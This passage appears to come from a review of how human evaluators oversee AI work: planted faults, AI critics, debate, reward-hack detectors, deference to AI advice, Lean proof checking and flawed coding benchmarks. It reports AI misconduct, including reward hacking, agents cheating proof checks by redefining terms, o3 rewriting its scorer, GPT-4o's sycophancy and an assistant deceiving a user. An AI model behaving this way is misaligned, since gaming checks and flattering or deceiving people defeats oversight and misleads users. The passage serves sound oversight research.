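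Later experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which one they planted. When they planted only one letter, students got no better at finding the other. When one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking may explain the difference, as it showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. An organisation that plants only familiar kinds of reward hack may therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a new one.

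Planting targets helped students even when they received no feedback on them. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who miss a planted target otherwise never learn that it was there.

The share of review time that planted cases take up depends on whether the aim is to measure detection or improve it. Evans and colleagues added cases too slowly for the radiologists to notice, which was enough to measure how many cancers they missed. To improve detection, Becker and colleagues planted far more, between a sixth and a quarter of all displays. A team that did the same would spend at least a sixth of its review time on work it already knew to be faulty.

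Evidence from real jobs is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted a system for projecting images of weapons into passengers' bags, compared with airports that had not. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people screen. None of these experiments involved reviewing programs or proofs, where a person may spend hours on one item instead of seconds.

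### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A 2025 Polish study measured how often 19 doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the rate fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards, across 1,443 unassisted examinations.

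The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. If the later patients were healthier or the clinics busier, the rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research and says it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

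| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it.

This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of the size seen in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian trial also had no control group, and it left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish measure could include.

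AI may also affect people who have yet to acquire a skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that colonoscopy trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures. That study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so it is weak evidence that AI improves training.

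### What a team's records would show

The approval rate is no better a warning sign here than for concealed faults, because it also rises when reviewers stop looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers take longer over more complicated work. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, a reviewer whose manager tracks review time can leave the page open without reading it.

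| Problem | What the records would show | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much output | Almost every change has a named reviewer, but comments and review time per line fall | Limit output to what people can review; comprehension audits | No trial of either |
| Rare faults | Reviewers miss more planted faults in daily work than in a test where half the items are faulty | Plant varied faults often, and point out any that reviewers miss | Partial success in laboratory searches; mixed results in real jobs |
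| Fading skill | Scores fall on work that reviewers judge without AI, even if their assisted scores hold up | Regular practice without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend | No trial of whether it prevents the loss |

Chan and colleagues suggest that when a fault comes to light later, the team could also record how serious it was, how long it went unnoticed and how much human and automated review the work had received. Keeping this record takes considerable effort and reveals problems only after the fact, but it connects lapses in review with the faults that got through.

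Planted faults can help a team tell the three problems apart. If reviewers are overloaded, they should miss more planted faults in busy weeks than in quiet ones. If they miss faults because faults are rare, they should do much better in a test where faults are frequent. If they have lost skill, they should do badly without AI even when faults are frequent and they have plenty of time. To recognise a loss of skill, the team needs scores from before its reviewers relied on AI, so it should test them without AI as early as it can.

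## Helping evaluators with AI critics, debate and formal proof

A sponsor can help evaluators who are overloaded or outmatched. Another AI model can point out faults, argue against a solution or score how suspicious it looks. In mathematics, a computer can check the whole proof, so people only have to judge the statement. Some of this help lets people catch more faults, but some of it leads them to accept faults they would have caught alone.

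### Critics that point out faults

A critic is an AI model that reads a task and a solution and writes a list of objections. A person then decides which objections are right. This should work if checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer who reads that a program crashes on an empty list can run it on an empty list to check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Paid workers wrote summaries of one aspect of a long text, such as a story's setting. They also wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other workers then listed the flaws they found in the summaries. Some saw eight objections from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Workers with this help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for workers without it, and took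 only slightly longer.

Workers with help also made more invalid objections, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without help, mainly because they made more objections overall. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged a similar share of objections valid in both cases, 71% with help and 73% without. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise some poor summaries but not explain what was wrong with them, so a critic's failure to object is weak evidence that a solution is sound.

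Two years later, a team at OpenAI tried critics on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained a model called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug.
2. AI models wrote several critiques of each altered program.
3. The contractors rated the critiques, knowing which bugs were there.
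4. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, so it could in principle learn to write objections that merely sound convincing. Telling the raters about the bugs reduced that risk, because they could see whether a critique had found a real bug.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the contractors who inserted them had tried to make them hard for an AI critic to find. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform their models. They attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly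 to shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries.

Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. The edited reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and the reviewers' main contribution was to remove invented bugs and trivial complaints. The edited reviews still contained more of these than reviews by people working alone.

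A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by having CriticGPT draft many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Raising the bonus is like lowering an evaluator's threshold for flagging. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive experiment for each one.

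McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

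The critiques probably don't account for all of this difference. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had objected to, which were likely to be worse than average. Some second raters may also have believed a fault the critic invented, and there was no reference answer to check their judgements against. The result still shows that a rating of "flawless" from one person is not very reliable.

The programs in these tests were usually short and fitted in one file. McAleese and colleagues did not study faults spread across many lines, which are common in the larger pieces of work AI agents now submit.

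### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise more capable systems. They hoped that if one debater defended a wrong answer, the other could show the judge where it was wrong.

Most experiments with human judges used reading questions, and the results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than "consultancy", in which one side argues for an answer and nobody objects. Their judges could not read the passage, so debaters could help by quoting it. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that the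 advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from supplying evidence rather than helping judges weigh it, so debate should help less when a reviewer already has the whole program or proof.

Elasky and colleagues' own experiment, from May 2026, is closer to a review of finished work because the judge can see both the task and the solution. One model proposes a solution, and a second model, the critic, can agree or disagree with it. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and no people took part.

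The researchers compared debate with consultancy. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
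|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

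In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

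A full debate may not be necessary. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Adding a second advocate for the solution did not produce the same benefit on the programming tasks. One independent critique therefore seems to provide most of the benefit using fewer resources, in an arrangement similar to pairing CriticGPT with a human reviewer.

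A sponsor can check both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions before giving human evaluators a critic. She can have the critic and the evaluators separately judge the same solutions with known faults, and see whether the critic does better. She can then add false objections to the critic's list and see whether the evaluators reject them.

Critics can also expose faults in a metric. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another set of programming tasks, and the transcripts revealed that some of the tests did not match the tasks' written instructions.

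### Detectors that score suspicion

A detector gives each piece of work a suspicion score, so people can review the most suspicious work first. In *RH-Detect* (October 2026), Quan, Opryshko and colleagues brought together examples of reward hacking from eleven public collections. They had six ordinary AI models read 5,021 examples from six of the collections and estimate the probability that each was a hack. About half of the examples were hacks.

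Their main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but a review also needs a cut-off for flagging them. When the researchers flagged every example with a score of at least 50 out of 100, Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 93.1% of examples correctly and flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. These figures imply that it missed about 10% of the hacks. If only 5% of real solutions were hacks and the detector had the same error rates on them, about 57% of the solutions it flagged would be hacks.

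It would probably perform worse on the work of AI agents. Two of the collections, MALT and TRACE, consist of long records in which an agent uses tools over many steps. The four strongest models with results for every collection were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The share of hacks that the four models caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Reviewers most need detectors for long records like these, because they have the least time to read them.

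The number of steps may not be the only cause, because the collections also differ in the length of their examples, the kinds of hack they contain and the source of their labels. People had reviewed the labels in only two of the six, MALT and TRACE. Labels in the other four came from AI judges, fixed rules or how the example was constructed. Some of the high scores on those four may therefore reflect more obvious, artificial hacks.

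Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each collection. Training usually helped, but on one collection the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729, so a detector trained on familiar hacks can get worse at recognising others. They also gave Qwen 3.5 Flash only the suspicious excerpts from each record. Its AUROC was 0.958 when it chose the excerpts itself and 0.879 when a weaker model chose them. A person who reads only what an AI model has selected could likewise miss faults. Nobody has used RH-Detect to measure how detectors affect people's accuracy.

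### Advice that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

People can correct an AI model only when they are right and it is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues studied how often this happens and whether AI help changes it, using 3,957 items from eight collections. People had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an answer to a question about a culture was true.

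The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each item got three judgements without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as the human answer. They deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for AI models, so the results do not measure how accurate models are in general.

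Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have been right on 78.0% of items. People also complemented Sonnet better than another model did. On the held-out test items, the best possible combination of Sonnet and people reached 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

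Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, to discourage people from simply choosing its top answer. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about. People answered the rest and could change Gemini's answers.

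| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Divided task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change on items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy on items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With suggested answers, people became much worse at correcting Sonnet. The share of all items on which they were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a sponsor who measured only that would not have noticed the decline.

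The robot tasks suggest that this kind of help could lead safety reviewers to approve more unsafe plans. People approved about 10% of the detailed plans that were unsafe when they had no help, 19% with suggested answers and 15% with a divided task. They also accepted more of the safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's suggestions. In the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one conversation, an AI assistant answered a question about the user's risk of an eating disorder in a way that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked without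 help recognised the deception. Of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions, two judged the assistant honest, although the list included the correct answer and the reason for it.

Dividing the task did not prevent this kind of deference. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

The study has several weaknesses. The participants were not specialists, and experts might be more willing to overrule an AI model. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and did not randomly assign people to them. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements about the robot, so they may have been unusually careful. The researchers classified items by the answers the models gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. For some factual questions, the models could search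 the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

Differences between the groups are still unlikely to explain the main pattern. A less able group would normally do worse on every kind of item. But people with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following the model.

Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the model's answer and an unaided or assisted human answer for each item, usually according to confidence. They tested 260 combinations of data and methods. Even when they picked the best rule after seeing the test results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement among the three people.

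The paper suggests two ways to preserve reviewers' independent judgement. Reviewers could give their own verdict before they see any advice, or the AI could show them evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues tested neither method themselves, but they cite an earlier study by Rishub Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but no verdict. Asking for a verdict first requires little from a sponsor and leaves a record of what her evaluators thought before the AI influenced them. When she tests an aid, she should include items on which its advice is wrong and report accuracy on those separately.

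### Asking specialists a smaller question

People may also do better if they have less to judge. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to estimate an AI system's accuracy when no single expert could grade its work.

Their method needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers, and a specialist for each answer. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether her answer is the right one. If she rules it out, they record whether the AI system had avoided it too. Let q be the share of these cases in which it had. The system's estimated accuracy is then

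(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q at 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. It is lower than q because a system can avoid the ruled-out answer and still choose another wrong one. Each of these judgements carries less information than a full answer, so in this example the sponsor would need almost four times as many judgements as full answers for an equally precise estimate.

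The method estimates average accuracy but does not show which individual answers are wrong. It also depends on the specialists being right about what they rule out. Most solutions that game a metric don't come with a short list of alternatives, so the method would help with only a few kinds of review.

### Formal proof and FrontierMath Erdős

Formal proof leaves people even less to check. When a proof is written in Lean, they only need to decide whether the short statement at the top expresses the right question.

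FrontierMath Erdős, a test of AI systems on unsolved problems, shows how this division of work operates. Adamczewski and Bloom describe four stages:

1. **Choosing the questions.** Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Where a problem was vague, he picked the version that he thought best captured its spirit.
2. **Writing the statements.** Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures repository. When it offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose one. An automated process wrote the other 18, and he compared each with the original problem.
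3. **Searching for a proof.** An AI agent tried to prove each statement or its opposite, working without internet access.
4. **Checking the proof.** A program called Comparator accepted or rejected the result without human involvement.

Comparator is designed for agents that may try to cheat. For example, an agent could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion to its list of assumptions. Comparator rejects both, because it requires the original statement and definitions and allows only Lean's three standard assumptions. Lean's core program, the kernel, then rechecks the whole proof. The agent cannot interfere by changing its own copy of Lean, since only the text of its proof leaves the sealed environment where it works. This isolation would have blocked o3's trick of rewriting the program that scored it. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator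 and the barriers around them.

With formal proof, checking takes much less human work. Five AI models each attempted all 68 conjectures, and no mathematician had to referee any of the 340 attempts, whereas First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 solutions. Within a budget of $300 per conjecture, an early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other models settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five.

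The approach still depends on having the right statement, as Erdős-75 showed. Bloom probably knows these problems as well as anybody, but he is one person, and the paper gives no error rate for his review.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős-741, for example, concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term mathematicians define in several ways. In an earlier project, an AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while it remained open under a third.

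Formal checking can also reject good work. An agent may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on a standard result that Lean's library lacks. Comparator would reject this argument just as it would a worthless attempt. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, which mathematicians might consider the best possible answer.

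The checker also cannot show how valuable a proof is. The oldest problem Astra settled, Erdős-1, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be. The proof does not show how large n has to be before the largest number can fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably supply this. He also found the argument easier to understand after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

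For Erdős-74, a question about colouring infinite graphs, the proof seems to show more than the formal statement requires. The statement requires only that a function with a certain property exists, but Bloom's reading of the proof suggests a specific one. Identifying that function was not part of Comparator's check.

Many goals outside mathematics would be hard to state formally. The software maintainers in METR's study often rejected patches for poor code quality, and a proof that a program gives the right output would not have answered that objection.

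## Deciding what to do when experts and the metric disagree

When a software maintainer rejects a patch that passed every test, the patch may be faulty, the tests may be faulty, or the maintainer may be mistaken. Knowing whether an expert rejected work that scored well or accepted work that scored poorly narrows the possibilities.

| | The solution serves the goal | The solution fails the goal |
|---|---|---|
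| **It passes the metric, but the evaluator objects** | The evaluator has raised a false alarm | The solution is faulty, and the metric did not catch it |
| **It fails the metric, but the evaluator approves** | The metric rejects sound work | The solution is faulty, and the evaluator did not notice |

The score and the objection cannot show which column a case belongs in, because they are what the dispute is about. An electrician who doesn't know whether a lamp has a bad bulb, fuse or switch replaces one part at a time. A sponsor can do much the same:

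1. Replace the evaluator. Mix the disputed solution with sound ones and give them to two or three other qualified people, without mentioning the objection. If nobody else picks it out, the first evaluator may be wrong.
2. Replace the solution. Run the metric on work known to be good, and on worthless work built to exploit the suspected gap. If the good work fails or the worthless work passes, the metric is faulty.
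3. Replace the metric. Judge the disputed solution by evidence that neither side has used, such as new tests written from the stated goal or a closely watched trial. If it fails, the solution is probably faulty.

More than one part can be at fault. If a faulty solution passes the metric, the metric has a gap that other solutions can exploit until somebody closes it. Replacing the evaluator gives the weakest evidence, since evaluators with the same training may share a blind spot. Replacing parts to find the fault is ordinary troubleshooting, but no experiment has tested it on gamed metrics.

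### A faulty solution: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automatic tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update because of the users' response.

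The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

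The testers' warning was right but vague. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The episode suggests that experienced people can sense a change that the tests don't cover, but not that they can identify what has gone wrong. OpenAI also doesn't report how many testers felt uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if testers had felt uneasy about every one, their unease about this one would mean little.

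The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model trained to win users' approval did well in it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

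Before this episode, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, said it would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. OpenAI did not specify in its promise how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a release.

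### A faulty metric: two coding benchmarks

Sometimes the metric rejects work that an expert would accept. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study of maintainers, was an attempt to remove such cases. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then reviewed each problem, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection.

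The experts flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, 68.3% failed the screening. One test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the AI could not see. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 problems in the new one, though part of the increase may be because the new benchmark has a larger share of easy problems.

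Many flawed problems passed even this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions |
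| The tests check things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one of three bugs, but the tests cover all three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and three developers had passed each of them in 2024. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model often failed, and this selection is better for finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax. It may also explain why METR's maintainers found only one problem out of 27 where a valid patch failed the tests.

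The benchmark also had an error that favoured the models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details of a later version of the software, among them a setting that the tests required but the description did not, so its score partly measured what it had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding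 test is broken* describes one task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. The engineers also thought that 9.4% of the benchmark had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had reached 80.3%, which was already a clue that something was wrong with the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Some of those passes could have come from tests that checked too little, and others from copying. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' own records.

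OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests. But it also reported that its own model had seen some of the answers and that some tests were too easy to pass, which both cast doubt on that model's high scores. The published examples are also easy to check without trusting OpenAI. For example, a programmer who fixed the bug behind "get_annotation" but gave her function another name would fail the tests.

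### A faulty evaluator: Move 37

In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals almost never played that kind of move so far from the edge, and experts watching the game first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal in AlphaGo's win.

These experts had learned in an environment that was almost ideal by Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But they had learned from games between people, so they had absorbed which moves people make as well as which moves win. Their surprise was therefore good evidence that the move was rare, but not that it was bad. A rule that let experts veto surprising moves would have blocked one of AlphaGo's best. Several of AlphaGo's odd moves in the fourth game, which it lost, really were errors, so strangeness is not a sign of quality either.

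People arguing about Move 37 had to wait only a few hours for the game's result to settle the question. Most sponsors have no final score to wait for, but an evaluator can still ask herself whether she objects to something the solution does or just finds it unfamiliar.

### Why people side with the metric

People who work with a measure often start to treat it as the goal, a tendency that accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager whose job is to please customers may come to see high survey scores as her goal. If an expert then tells her that customers are unhappy despite a high score, she may conclude that the expert is wrong.

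In two experiments reported in *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a company's strategy than when it depended on several. The tendency persisted even when the researchers removed the incentive. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation.

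*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that people surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. Flexibility may also help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) found less surrogation among managers working on product innovation when the measurement system was more flexible.

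A separate experiment suggests how large the effect of pay can be. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. After a warning that lower-quality water could harm vulnerable residents, they chose among nine cheaper treatments, all within the official limits. Half received a fixed bonus and half received 20% of the savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, about one standard deviation apart. But the performance-pay group earned more by saving more, so some of them may have understood the goal and wanted the money.

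The scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo is just as hard to interpret. Its staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent while the bank was tracking "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. An article reprinted in the NZ Herald points out that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships and that cross-selling was only the metric. But staff also faced sales quotas, bonuses and relentless pressure, any of which could have led them to cheat even if they hadn't confused the metric with the goal. The bank later stopped paying for cross-selling, dropped its sales goals and began using at least a dozen measures of how well it served customers.

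These studies concern business decisions, so applying them to reviews takes some inference. They suggest that evaluators should help choose the goal, since meeting to discuss a goal that someone else chooses may achieve little. They also suggest that nobody whose pay depends on the metric should have the final say in a dispute about it. Paying people on several metrics may help, but only if the metrics have different gaps. For example, GPT-4o scored well on many metrics before its release, but none of them measured sycophancy.

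### The case against letting hunches win

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) uses the GPT-4o release to illustrate how strongly researchers and engineers prefer measurements to gut feeling. It quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." That is a poor general rule. People retell the hunches that came true and forget the rest, and Lambert also notes that models that seem strange are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. Simple formulas also have a much better record than human judges in the studies that Kahneman and Klein cite.

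A veto becomes more costly as more people hold it. Suppose each of ten testers has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a perfectly good update, and that their feelings are independent. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If any single tester could stop a release, the company would hold back about two thirds of its good updates. Also, when nobody has named the fault, developers can only keep changing the model until the testers feel comfortable, which turns the testers' comfort into another metric for the model to exploit.

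MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* compares blaming metrics for bad management to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. It argues that serious leaders know about Goodhart's law and hold themselves accountable for the metrics they choose. That is fair, but a careful leader can still unknowingly choose a metric that doesn't fully match her goal, as OpenAI did with two benchmarks in a row. An expert's doubt may be the first sign of the mismatch.

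### When a doubt should delay a release

Most of these objections are much stronger against a veto than against a short delay to investigate. A delay is worth its cost when

p × s × L > D

where p is the chance that the doubt is justified, s is the share of real faults that extra testing would find, L is the harm from releasing a faulty version, and D is the cost of waiting. Suppose that a week's delay costs 1 unit, a faulty release costs 20, and a week of testing would find half of all real faults. A delay then makes sense if p is above 10%.

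To estimate p, a sponsor needs to know how testers have reacted to past releases. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers report an unexplained doubt about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 30 faulty ones and about 143 sound ones, so p is 30 out of 173, or about 17%. That is enough to justify the delay. If abandoning the update would mean a loss of 10 units, p would have to exceed 50% to justify it, so the same doubt would not be enough.

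Few organisations have these figures yet. Until they do, a sponsor could use rougher rules:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
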